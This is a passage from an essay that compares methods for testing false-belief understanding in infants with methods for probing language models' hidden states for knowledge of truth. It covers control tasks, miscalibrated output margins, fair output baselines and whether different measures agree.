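selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that does well on both tasks has low selectivity, and its success on the real task is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that small neural networks, a popular kind of probe, could be much less selective than linear ones with similar accuracy on the real task.

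The closest equivalent for a truth probe is to shuffle the "true" and "false" labels on the training statements and retrain it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* includes a check of this kind and concludes that advantages of around one percentage point are not evidence, because picking the best of 29 layers can produce them by chance.

Control tasks measure how much a probe can learn from arbitrary labels, but not which feature it uses when the labels are real. A probe that has learned to detect familiar names can still have high selectivity.

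Probes trained without labels have a different problem. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues examined contrast-consistent search, the method that relies on a statement and its negation having opposite truth values. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains a certain word, and let f be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Now suppose the probe gives the "Yes" version of the question the probability p⁺ = f and the "No" version p⁻ = 1 − f. The loss is

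(f − (1 − (1 − f)))² + min(f, 1 − f)² = 0 + 0.

This is the lowest possible loss, whatever the feature is.

Farquhar and colleagues also showed that this happens in practice. They added one of two irrelevant words, chosen at random, to the end of each text, and the probes often learned to detect the word instead of the answer. In another experiment, the text included a character's opinion, and probes learned to detect that opinion. The second result matters more because ordinary text is full of opinions, so a method meant to find what the model knows may instead find what someone in the text thinks.

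### Recall, difficulty and wording

A probe trained with labels has to find something that correlates with truth, but many things do. One is whether the model is recalling something. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's false answers into those with no basis in what the model learned in training and those that come from a strong but misleading association. A hypothetical example of the second kind is a model that names the city where a scientist worked when asked where the scientist was born.

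Cheang and colleagues found that hidden states for the first kind form distinct clusters, so a probe can detect them. For answers based on a misleading association, the hidden states largely overlap with those for correct answers, and the standard detection methods fail. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, not whether the answer is true. Like the added condition in Kulke and colleagues' experiment, these errors separate two things that usually go together, in this case recalling something learned and giving a true answer.

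The difficulty of the question could also produce the signal. Some questions are hard for every model, so a probe could predict which answers will be wrong without detecting anything specific to the model it reads. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by using one model's hidden states to predict whether another model would answer a question correctly. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems.

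On the full sets, a probe of a model's own states generally predicted that model's success no better than the best probe of another model's states. Only Gemma had a reliable advantage, of about 0.02 in AUROC on factual questions. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 72% to 83% of questions. A signal that predicts one model's success therefore also predicts another's well, which could hide any knowledge a model has only about itself.

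The researchers therefore tested the probes, without retraining them, on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own states now had a reliable advantage of between 0.015 and 0.034 in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but they had no advantage on maths questions. The factual advantage first appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers and grew in later layers, which would make sense if it came from each model recalling its own stored facts.

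This is real evidence of something private to each model, but it is limited. Based on the percentages that Ashuach and colleagues report, the AUROC of the models' own probes on these questions was only about 0.50 to 0.57, averaged over layers. The advantage may also be overstated, because a probe of the other model's states partly detects whether that other model will succeed, and on these questions the other model succeeds exactly when the first one fails.

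A simpler control predicts the label from the question's text alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* uses four sets of features for this, from the words in the question to its subject and expected difficulty. The hidden states count as informative only if a probe on them predicts the label better than the best of the four sets. Villuri and colleagues make a related comparison with surface features of the answers.

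To make the test harder, the author wrote questions whose answers were probably in the training data but that small models usually get wrong, such as who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Without such questions, nearly all the wrong answers would be to questions about recent events, and a probe could succeed by detecting a recent year.

The results depend heavily on what the probe predicts and on the model. Hidden states added three percentage points or less when the probe predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, which is within the noise. They added 7.4 points when it predicted whether the model would refuse or make something up, and 16.3 points for the same prediction on Gemma 2 2B. The author argues that hidden states must contain the decision to refuse in some form, because the model makes that decision, but need not represent whether an answer is correct,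 because that also depends on the world.

For Llama 3.2 3B, the gain over text features was only 2.2 points on refusals, but 21 to 25 points on correct answers in two standard sets of trivia questions. On one of them, PopQA, the gain was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and only 5.8 for a Qwen model larger than Llama, so the difference has more to do with how the models were trained than with their size. Text features can account for most of the correctness signal in one model but leave much of it unexplained in another.

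The controls in the two fields correspond fairly closely:

| Simpler cause | Control with people | Control with models |
|---|---|---|
| The measuring procedure | Give every film the same timing | Train the probe on random labels |
| Something striking but irrelevant | Remove the agent but keep the movements | Add an irrelevant word and see if the probe follows it |
| Something that usually goes with belief or truth | Let the woman see the ball leave | Test on false answers that the model recalls strongly |
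| A rule based on public information | Vary what infants know about a blindfold | Use another model's hidden states |
| The look of the scene or the wording | Repeat the scene without the key | Predict from the question's text alone |

Controls are much easier to run on models than on infants. A researcher can add a word to ten thousand questions in an afternoon, whereas Heyes was still asking for a control with inanimate objects nine years after the first infant study.

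### Whether a separate explanation for each result is simpler

Defenders of early competence reply to all these rival explanations that a single hypothesis, that infants understand false belief, predicted positive results in more than 25 reports, by Scott and Baillargeon's count. Critics, by contrast, explain one result by association, another by distraction and a third by the timing of a button press. Defenders argue that even if each explanation is simple, the combination is not simple. They add that critics devised many of these explanations after seeing the results, and that with enough freedom to do so, a critic could explain away any finding.

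Heyes accepts part of this. She calls it "easy but unhelpful" to offer a different alternative for each experiment, so she tried to explain them all by novelty. *Is submentalizing part of the genetic tool-kit of human social cognition?*, on the Cognition and Culture site, notes that her account depends on two processes, novelty and interference with memory. She replies to such arguments that a theory can be simple in several ways. The belief hypothesis is easier to use, while hers relies on processes that psychologists already accept in many species, and nobody knows how to weigh one advantage against the other.

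The objection is also weaker if researchers publish mainly the experiments that work. Suppose laboratories try 100 designs, and 25 happen to contain some cue that makes infants look the predicted way. If only those 25 are published, they will seem to support a single hypothesis, even though the correct explanation differs in each case. Nobody knows how closely this resembles what happened, but the failed replications make it more plausible than it was in 2014.

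It is better to judge the rival explanations by what they predict before the results are in. Heyes's account implied that removing the key would make no difference, but it did. Ball tracking implied that looking would be the same in all three of Kulke and colleagues' conditions, but they did not find this. Once an explanation has made a wrong prediction, critics can't defend it by saying that it is simple.

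A separate explanation for each result is much easier to accept for language models than for infants, because an infant brings the same mind to every experiment, while researchers usually train a new probe for each dataset. Training picks out whatever separates the labels in that dataset, so we should expect different probes to rely on different cues unless there is evidence otherwise. Researchers can test this by applying a probe to new material without retraining it. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed that test when the statements contained "not".

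*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* tested whether probes for correct answers transfer between three sets of questions. For Qwen and Gemma, the probes' advantage over always guessing the more common label collapsed. The Llama probe kept 81% of its advantage, so it was evidently not relying on a quirk of one dataset. It could still be detecting how strongly Llama recalls the person or thing in the question. That signal would be useful on all three sets but would fail on the confident errors that Cheang and colleagues describe.

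## Whether the outward answer was measured fairly

A probe that detects truth is evidence of hidden knowledge only if the model's answers are less accurate than the probe's verdicts, and a poorly designed question can make the answers less accurate. Psychologists have long worried that three-year-olds fail the Maxi test because of how experimenters ask the question. With a language model, researchers can look for this kind of fault directly, because they can read the scores the model gives to possible answers.

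### A cut-off in the wrong place

A model can rank conclusions well and still answer badly, as these four invented margins show:

| Conclusion | Valid? | Logit margin | Answer | Margin minus 3.5 | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 5 | YES | 1.5 | YES |
| B | yes | 4 | YES | 0.5 | YES |
| C | no | 3 | YES | −0.5 | NO |
| D | no | 2 | YES | −1.5 | NO |

Both valid conclusions have higher margins than both invalid ones, so the AUROC of the margin is 1. But every margin is above zero, so the model always answers YES and gets only half the answers right. Villuri and colleagues measure this kind of shift as

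offset = average margin ÷ standard deviation of the margins,

which here is 3.5 / 1.12, or about 3.1. Subtracting 3.5 from every margin keeps them in the same order and makes all four answers right.

Qwen3-0.6B, the model that answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, had an offset of 4.6. The researchers chose a new cut-off and, as with the probe, tested it only on logical structures they had not used to choose it. The best cut-off was about 2.9 each time and raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the cut-off worked equally well.

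The median works only because half the conclusions are valid. The model wasn't told this, so part of the correction comes from the researcher. However, adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. The offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01 and accuracy rose to about 81%, while the order of the margins stayed broadly similar (a rank correlation of 0.79). A better prompt could therefore bring out most of this knowledge without access to the model's internals.

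Other evidence points to the way the model answers. When the researchers negated the question, which reversed every correct answer, the model still mostly answered YES. Of its 40 NO answers, 32 were for invalid conclusions, for which NO was now wrong. The model apparently detected that something was wrong with these conclusions but did not adjust to the new question.

The researchers then varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, such as YES and NO, accuracy was lower when the offset was larger (a rank correlation of −0.93), but the quality of the ranking changed much less. The offset depends on the prompt, so a cut-off fitted to one wording worked less well on others.

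Moving the cut-off can't fix every bad answer format. In another 30 combinations, the models had to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one order of the options, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.03, which means it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. An 8-billion-parameter model was right 84.8% of the time when it could write freely, partly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. When the researchers restricted it to those two words, it was right 94.3% of the time.

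The 0.6-billion-parameter model already had an offset of 2.6 and nearly always answered YES before it was trained to please human raters, so that training did not introduce its bias toward YES. The 4-billion-parameter model had almost no offset at the same stage.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or undetected

When a model's answers contain no information, Villuri and colleagues compare the margin with a probe to distinguish three cases:

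| Case | Margin | Probe | What should improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks well | ranks well | a new cut-off or a better prompt |
| Concealed | close to guessing | ranks well | access to hidden states |
| Undetected | close to guessing | close to guessing | nothing, as far as the probe can show |

Only the concealed case fits the usual picture of hidden knowledge, in which the truth is present in the hidden states but does not reach the output. Real results can fall between the cases, and the logic task is mostly miscalibrated with a little concealment:

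| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the margin falls from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the output scores already contain most of what a probe would find.

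That is a fair reading, but the fall in the probe's advantage from 0.076 to 0.008 exaggerates the change, because the largest model's margin already has an AUROC of 0.98, which leaves little room for improvement. The smallest model's margin puts 11.3% of pairs in the wrong order, and the probe reduces that by about two-thirds. The largest model's margin gets only 2% of pairs wrong, and the probe reduces that by about two-fifths. The second estimate is uncertain because the confidence interval for the advantage at 8B begins barely above zero.

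The 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 of the 1,200 questions wrongly, and the probe gave the right verdict on about 52 of these (63%). But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 questions that the model got right. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's verdicts would therefore give a net gain of only about 22 correct answers.

The probe is also partly detecting that false conclusions sound odd. A probe of the smallest model scored 0.962 with the premises and still scored 0.817 without them. The difference was much larger for invalid conclusions made by swapping the roles of the things in a sentence, which keeps the same words. On these, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so it was detecting something about how the conclusion related to the premises.

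To remove this cue completely, Villuri and colleagues made a maze task. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model must classify a proposed final position as correct or incorrect. Each incorrect position is the correct one for another path with the same number of moves, so incorrect positions look no different from correct ones. A probe given only the proposed position scored exactly 0.5.

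The smallest model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, its margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to guessing. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The method evidently doesn't produce evidence of hidden knowledge in every case, and the short paths serve as a positive control for the long ones. Villuri and colleagues say that the model can't follow the long paths silently. This is plausible, but their evidence is largely the same low scores, and a different kind of probe might detect hidden knowledge there.

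Concealment was also greatest on the short paths. The probe's advantage there, 0.118, is larger than for any model on the logic task, although the probe itself is much less accurate. If this pattern holds more widely, hidden knowledge may be most common on problems a model can partly solve, but one small model and one task are not much evidence for that.

### Answers in free text

An observer can learn much more from a paragraph than from a one-word answer. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, and two other language models judged which were correct. The researchers compared how well correctness could be predicted from the hidden states, using probes, and from ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the visible features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 under a strict standard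 and 0.970 under a lenient one, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the hidden states.

These models usually failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which anyone could spot without looking inside the model. Earlier marking by keyword had hidden this problem. It rated 15.7% of the answers as correct, compared with 5.5% for the strict judges, and partly measured what an answer looked like. With keyword marking, the visible features and the hidden states scored about the same (0.870 and 0.856).

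A successful probe of free text is not evidence of hidden knowledge until researchers have checked what can be learned from the text alone. The hidden states may still contain knowledge of what is correct.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports several such checks on one model, which runs the same layers four times for each token. Before the model had stated its answer to a logic problem, a probe used the first 48 tokens of its reasoning to predict whether the answer would be right. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. This gap looks like a large amount of hidden knowledge.

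On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin found that token probabilities and simple facts about each question together predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states improved the AUROC by about 0.05, which may have been due to chance. But question difficulty could not explain all of the probe's success, because when one answer to a question was right and another was wrong, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. Kirin then fine-tuned another language model to read the same 48 tokens, and it did about as well as the probe. Much of the information was therefore in the visible text, although it took a language model to extract it.

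### The choice of output baseline

In multiple-choice tests, the result can depend on which output score researchers compare with the hidden states. The simplest method, cloze scoring, uses the probability of the model writing each answer after the question. A true answer can get a low score this way if its wording is unusual. Another method labels the options with letters and compares the model's scores for the letters.

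The direction that Armstrong and colleagues found in the hidden states beat cloze scoring by up to 32 percentage points on factual questions, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. But cloze scoring was their main comparison throughout, and a lettered format might have brought out more of the models' knowledge, so these leads don't show that the output lacked it. The comparison on TruthfulQA was also uneven, because they used labelled TruthfulQA questions to find the direction, while cloze scoring used none. A direction found with science questions did not work on TruthfulQA.

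Letters are not always the fairest choice either, since one model ranked its letter answers backwards. Researchers therefore have to try several output formats, and should choose between them on separate data. Otherwise the best of many formats will look better than it is, for the same reason that the best of many layers does.

Even the model's "output" can mean different things. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three models that accept images and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" Probes of the hidden states could recover nearly everything in the scene. The scores for "Yes" and "No" contained mainly information that affected the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture. But when the researchers used more of the model's highest-scoring tokens, they could also predict the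 sphere's material and size, which they had not asked about.

So a fact can be hidden from someone who reads only the answer, partly visible to someone who sees two scores, and plain to someone who sees a hundred. Many companies let users see the top 20 scores. Anyone who claims that a model has hidden knowledge should specify which of these observers it is hidden from.

The fairest comparison would use everything on the output side at once. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, came close to doing this with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained a predictor of errors on the question, the answer, its length and format, the token probabilities, and how well repeated answers agreed. They then added the hidden states and calculated

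gain = AUROC(outputs and hidden states) − AUROC(outputs alone).

This comparison gives both sides the same labelled examples, unlike one between a trained probe and a raw logit margin. One task was to name the official identifier of a cybersecurity technique or weakness, and an answer counted as an error if the identifier it gave did not exist. The other task was multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. The table below shows the multiple-choice results with the models' full responses included. The last column is the gain as a share of the pairs that the outputs alone put in the wrong order.

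| Model and task | Outputs | Hidden states | Both | Gain | Share of wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 17% |

Hidden states alone predict errors better on identifiers than on multiple choice, but they add much less to the baseline on identifiers. The identifier's name by itself predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.983, so the hidden states could add little. Llama often explained its multiple-choice answers, and when the baseline included those explanations, the gain from adding hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Leaving out the token probabilities and repeated answers increased the gain for both models, but only because it made the baseline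 worse.

Li and colleagues emphasise how small the gains on identifiers are. They look better in the last column, where hidden states removed about a seventh to a sixth of the remaining ranking errors in all four cases, a modest but fairly consistent contribution.

Researchers can also make the comparison in the other direction, by adding a model's outputs to a probe. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that the probability of a sentence added little to a probe that detected whether the sentence was grammatical. Probabilities and probe scores were only moderately correlated, so the probe was not just recovering the probability. But the model computes its probabilities from hidden states, so we should expect them to add little to a probe of those states. This result is therefore weaker support for hidden knowledge than a gain from adding a probe to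 the outputs would be.

### What remains for the defender

Gekhman and colleagues judged both the probe and the output scores by how well they ranked answers, so a badly placed cut-off can't explain the gap they found. A better objection is that they trained only the probe. If researchers repeated the study but also trained the output scores, as Li and colleagues did, and most of the 40% gap remained, that would be strong evidence of hidden knowledge.

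Nor can it explain the four-point lead of Burns and colleagues' probe, since they had already adjusted the models' answers for it.

The defender can also reply that knowledge in the logit margin is still hidden from ordinary users, who see only YES. This is true, and it matters to anyone who judges a model by its answers. But it is much weaker than the claim that the truth can be found only in the model's hidden states. The remedy is also different, since someone who wants better answers from the model that always says YES should start with a better prompt.

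The evidence so far suggests that hidden states contain a little knowledge that a good output baseline misses, at least in models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Comparing a trained probe with a model's first answer produces a large gap, but the evidence doesn't support hidden knowledge on that scale. The gap could be larger or smaller in much larger models.

### Whether the question is fair to three-year-olds

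Psychologists had a similar argument about the false-belief test before anyone had tried it on infants. In *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, Bloom and German (2000) pointed out that three-year-olds also fail tests of the same form that don't involve beliefs. In one, an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the photograph shows. In another, the experimenter puts a marble in a box and then hides the box with a screen. The experimenter moves a second marble from a copy of the box to a copy of a basket, in full view, and asks where the marble behind the screen is.

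If young children also fail tests that don't require them to consider anyone's belief, their failure on the Maxi test may not be about belief. Older autistic children, by contrast, pass these other tests but still fail the false-belief one. Bloom and German conclude that we can learn something about what a young child understands when the child passes the false-belief test, but little when the child fails it.

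The second half of that conclusion needs care because a fixed response can produce correct answers. The model that always says YES was right about all 600 valid conclusions, but this doesn't show that it could recognize validity. Children can have fixed responses too. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* describes an experiment in which children answered by moving a mat to one of two boxes. Of 47 children, 24 chose the box with the object in it both when the character's belief was true and when it was false. If the experiment had used only true-belief stories, all 24 would have seemed to understand the character's belief.

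*Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl* used true-belief stories as a control for this reason. In an earlier study, about 80% of three-year-olds seemed to pass when they finished a false-belief story by moving a doll instead of answering a question. In the replication, 58% moved the doll to the correct box when its belief was false and 62% when its belief was true, and neither figure is reliably above chance. Only 24 children chose a box in both stories, of whom six were correct both times and six were wrong both times.

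An easier test may also stop measuring the ability in question. Wellman and colleagues discuss one in which Cookie Monster says "I think my cookie is in the red box" and an experimenter immediately asks where he thinks it is. More than 85% of children aged two and a half to three answered correctly, but they could have done so by repeating his words. Failure on such a test is more informative. In another study, a woman said she thought a hidden cup was white. Three-year-olds who knew it was blue said she thought it was blue, even though they could have answered correctly by repeating her words.

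Wellman and colleagues found that asking where Maxi would look *first* when he came back improved scores only among older children. If young children fail because the wording is unclear, the clearer question should have helped them most. Their broader argument against early competence was that easier tests helped children of all ages about equally, but Setoh and colleagues' two-and-a-half-year-olds later passed a low-demand version. In *Minds, Modules, and Meta‐Analysis*, Scholl and Leslie (2001) replied that the analysis was useful as a method but did not advance our understanding of the mechanisms behind these abilities.

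Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested language models for the pattern that early competence predicts in children. In one comparison, they asked models which of two sentences was more grammatical, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the easier version, they checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. In another comparison, models either wrote the answer to a puzzle or, in the easier version, chose between given answers. Models scored higher on the easier versions, and the difference was largest for models that were smaller or had less training.

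Some of this difference could come from guessing. A model guessing at random can get half of the two-option puzzles right, but will rarely write the correct answer. The grammar comparison doesn't have this problem, since both versions offer two options. The correction for Qwen's offset fits the same pattern. It raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 31 points, to well above chance, and barely changed the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy.

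By the standards that Wellman and colleagues set for children, then, the case that a test hides an existing ability is stronger for small language models than it was for three-year-olds in 2001. The comparison is only between the arguments, and Hu and Frank stress that they don't consider a small model to be like a young child. Researchers can check the argument about models more directly because they can calculate how far a model's margins have shifted, while psychologists have to infer from a pattern of right and wrong answers whether a child was leaning towards the right one. The nearest equivalent for children may be to have them bet counters on where a character will look, as Ruffman et al. (2001) did in *Does eye gaze indicate implicit knowledge of false belief?* Betting lets a child express a weak preference, but the child also has to understand how to bet.

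## Whether different measures of the same ability agree

Psychologists can't observe understanding directly, so they check a test of it against other tests. If tests that look different rank the same people in a similar order, the tests have convergent validity, which is evidence that they measure the same ability.

Explicit false-belief tasks agree fairly well with one another. Children start to pass superficially different versions at around age four, and *How robust are egocentric and altercentric interference effects in social cognition* treats this as a sign of a common capacity. Children who pass one version also tend to pass related tasks. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* reports that these correlations remain after controlling for age and verbal intelligence, which matters because older and more verbally able children do better on almost any test that involves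 questions.

False-belief tests also agree with some tasks that don't involve beliefs. In the false-sign task, a signpost points to a place where an object no longer is, and the child says where the sign shows it to be. Children who pass the false-belief test tend to pass this one too. Convergent validity shows that tests have something in common but doesn't identify what it is. Here, the shared ability may be handling conflicting perspectives in general.

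The correlations can also be modest. In *Testing the stability of theory of mind*, Poulin-Dubois, Azar and colleagues (2020) gave 61 children aged four to six one task about where someone will look for a cat and another about what someone thinks is in a plaster box. Scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.28. Agreement can be even weaker in older participants. *Empirical Failures of the Claim* reports that two popular tests, one using stories and the other photographs of eyes, correlate at only 0.089 on average across 27 samples.

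### Several implicit tasks with the same children

In *How (not) to measure infant Theory of Mind*, Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds three tasks that provided four measures. The children first watched Southgate and colleagues' original films. Next, an experimenter put two unfamiliar toys in two boxes and left, and a second adult swapped the toys. The experimenter came back, pointed at one box and asked for "the Sefo" inside it. A child who understands that the experimenter missed the swap should offer him the toy from the other box. Finally, the children watched a new film in which a man reached into one of two boxes, while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked and how much their pupils widened. In the last two tasks, about half the children saw versions in which the man's belief was true.

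As a group, the children did badly on the first two tasks. Among those who had passed the training film, 10 of 14 looked first at the correct window in version A, but only 2 of 16 did in version B, as if they were following the ball. In the toy task, 63% chose the wrong box, the one the experimenter pointed at. The children did better on the pupil measure, where their pupils widened by 11% when the man's reach contradicted his false belief and by 4% when it matched.

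The measures also mostly did not agree. Correlations between anticipatory looking in version A and the four other scores ranged from −0.25 to 0.18. Looking time and pupil size correlated at 0.71 among the 22 children who saw the contradictory reach first. But both measures came from the same children watching the same film, and this correlation used the pupil's absolute size, not how much it widened. Pupil widening correlated with performance on the toy task at 0.68 when the beliefs were true and at −0.04 when they were false.

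Two studies of younger infants had similar results. Yott and Poulin-Dubois (2016) compared a looking-time test of false belief with implicit tests of desires and intentions and found no systematic pattern, according to Dörrenberg and colleagues. In *Probing the depth of infants' theory of mind*, Poulin-Dubois and Yott (2017) gave 18-month-olds two sets of tasks, one based on looking time and the other on helping. Each set tested their understanding of intention, desire, true belief and false belief. Infants' scores on the looking-time and helping tasks were not reliably related for any of the four concepts.

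The results for intention and desire are a reason for caution about the false-belief result. Few psychologists doubt that 18-month-olds understand something about what people want. If two tests of that understanding don't agree either, the problem may be that looking and helping are hard to compare, whichever concept is being tested.

### Whether infants' scores predict later answers

If infants already understand false belief and fail the explicit task only because of the question they are asked, those who do well on an infant test at 18 months might also pass the explicit task earlier. Thoermer and colleagues reported some evidence of this in 2012. Anticipatory looking at 18 months predicted success at age four on a task about an object's location, but not on one about the contents of a box. The infant test was also about location, so the two location tasks may have shared something more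 superficial than an understanding of belief.

A later report on the same German children weakens that objection, because it linked their infant scores to both kinds of task at 50, 60 and 70 months. But another study of this sample found no link between those scores and a test of false belief in a moral story. As a group, the 18-month-olds had looked at the two places about equally. Individual children may still have differed in real ways, but it's unclear what those differences were.

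Other studies found that infants who lost interest in a repeated action sooner did better at about age four on tests of understanding minds. This is a weaker kind of continuity, since how quickly an infant gets used to an event may reflect general attention or learning. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues found only one study in which responses to the test events themselves predicted later scores.

Their own two studies found no continuity. In the first, 42 children had usable scores on both a looking-time test of false belief in infancy and explicit tests at four to six, and the correlation was −0.18. In the second, 63 children took a version of the helping task at 18 months and a broader set of explicit tests at an average age of about four years and eight months, and the correlation was −0.10.

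Some of these tests worked badly. In the second study, 51% of the infants chose the correct box, which is about what guessing would produce. Later, only 15% of the children passed the test about the contents of a plaster box, and only 30% had guessed that the box would contain plasters. A child who doesn't know what the box normally holds can't work out what someone else would expect to find in it.

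### How noise limits a correlation

The main reply to these null results is that infant measures are too noisy to correlate with anything. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from stable differences between children. Psychologists often estimate it by testing the same children twice and correlating the results. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, then

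observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

*Individual Differences in Infant Oculomotor Behavior* reports reliabilities between 0.38 and 0.75 for several measures of attention in about 20 infants. In the table, two abilities truly correlate at 0.5 and both measures are equally reliable. The last column gives the number of children a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

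| Reliability of each measure | Highest correlation possible | Observed if the true correlation is 0.5 | Children needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 | about 54 |
| 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | about 215 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | about 3,100 |

Most of Dörrenberg and colleagues' correlations were each based on data from 21 to 50 children. With 21 children, a correlation has to reach about 0.43 to differ reliably from zero, so their study could easily have missed a real relationship.

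False-belief measures may be closer to the bottom row than the top. In Dörrenberg and colleagues' study, first looks in the two training films correlated at −0.36, apparently because the toy had changed sides and many children looked where the hand had last appeared. In Poulin-Dubois and colleagues' first study, the older children also took an anticipatory-looking test, which the researchers scored by both first look and looking time. The two scores correlated at 0.07, although they came from the same three seconds of looking.

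Measurement noise can't explain every null result, however. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues' explicit score combined two tasks that correlated at 0.28, so by a standard formula its reliability was (2 × 0.28) / (1 + 0.28), or about 0.44. If the infant measure had a reliability of 0.38, perfect continuity (a true correlation of 1) would produce an observed correlation of √(0.38 × 0.44), or about 0.41. The observed correlation was −0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.46 to 0.13. This excludes perfect continuity but not a true correlation of 0.3, which would appear as about 0.12. Perfect continuity would fit within the interval only if the infant score's reliability were below about 0.04.

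The one defensible explanation for it being that low is that all 18-month-olds understand false belief equally well, so every difference in their scores is noise. The test could still show that infants as a group understand false belief, because noise averages out over a group. But a defender who takes this position can't also cite Thoermer and colleagues' result as support, because that result depends on real differences between infants.

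### Probes trained on different tasks

For language models, the equivalent question is whether probes trained on different datasets detect the same thing. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued in 2023 that they largely do, because a direction in the hidden states that separated true from false statements on one topic also worked for other topics and sentence structures. All the statements were factual claims, though, so the tests that agreed were rather similar.

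Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested a wider range, with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and ten datasets, including trivia, maths and film reviews. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was right. The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about Connecticut's capital. For one Mistral model, the probe's AUROC there was 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on maths, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the best output scores. Using the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers improved accuracy, by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of question that the model usually got wrong.

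Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other datasets. Most AUROC scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general truth signal because they had replaced any score below 0.5 with one minus its value, which counted a probe that ranked the answers backwards as a success. When they subtracted the score of their best output measure, the probes had little advantage except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two factual-recall datasets or two common-sense reasoning datasets. They conclude that the models encode several distinct notions of truth.

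Subtracting the output score is a good way to test whether a probe provides information beyond the outputs, but a less good way to test whether tasks share a signal. If uncertainty about an answer affects both the hidden states and the token probabilities in every task, the subtraction would remove a signal that the tasks do share.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of probes trained on seven datasets. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs of probes scored below 0.5. The probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions scored above 0.7, and each worked well on the other's questions, while the biology and maths probes differed from the rest. A probe trained on six of the datasets did not work well on the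 seventh, and neither did the best combination of the six separate probes.

Calling the probes "orthogonal" overstates the result. Each probe had 3,584 weights, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. A similarity of 0.3 would be much larger than expected by chance, although some of it could come from general properties of the hidden states.

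Cosine similarity can also be misleading because it gives every dimension equal weight, even those that barely vary. Take an invented hidden state of two unrelated numbers, with variances of 1 and 0.01, and two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Then

cosine similarity = (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8,

correlation of their scores = (1 − 9 × 0.01) / (1 + 9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.83.

The probes point in nearly opposite directions but largely agree about the items.

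Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a corrected similarity that amounts to this second calculation, the kind of correlation psychologists compute between two tests. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the corrected similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for cosine similarity. This is less surprising than it sounds, because if a dataset's own probe is nearly perfect, any probe whose scores correlate highly with that probe's scores will also do well on that dataset.

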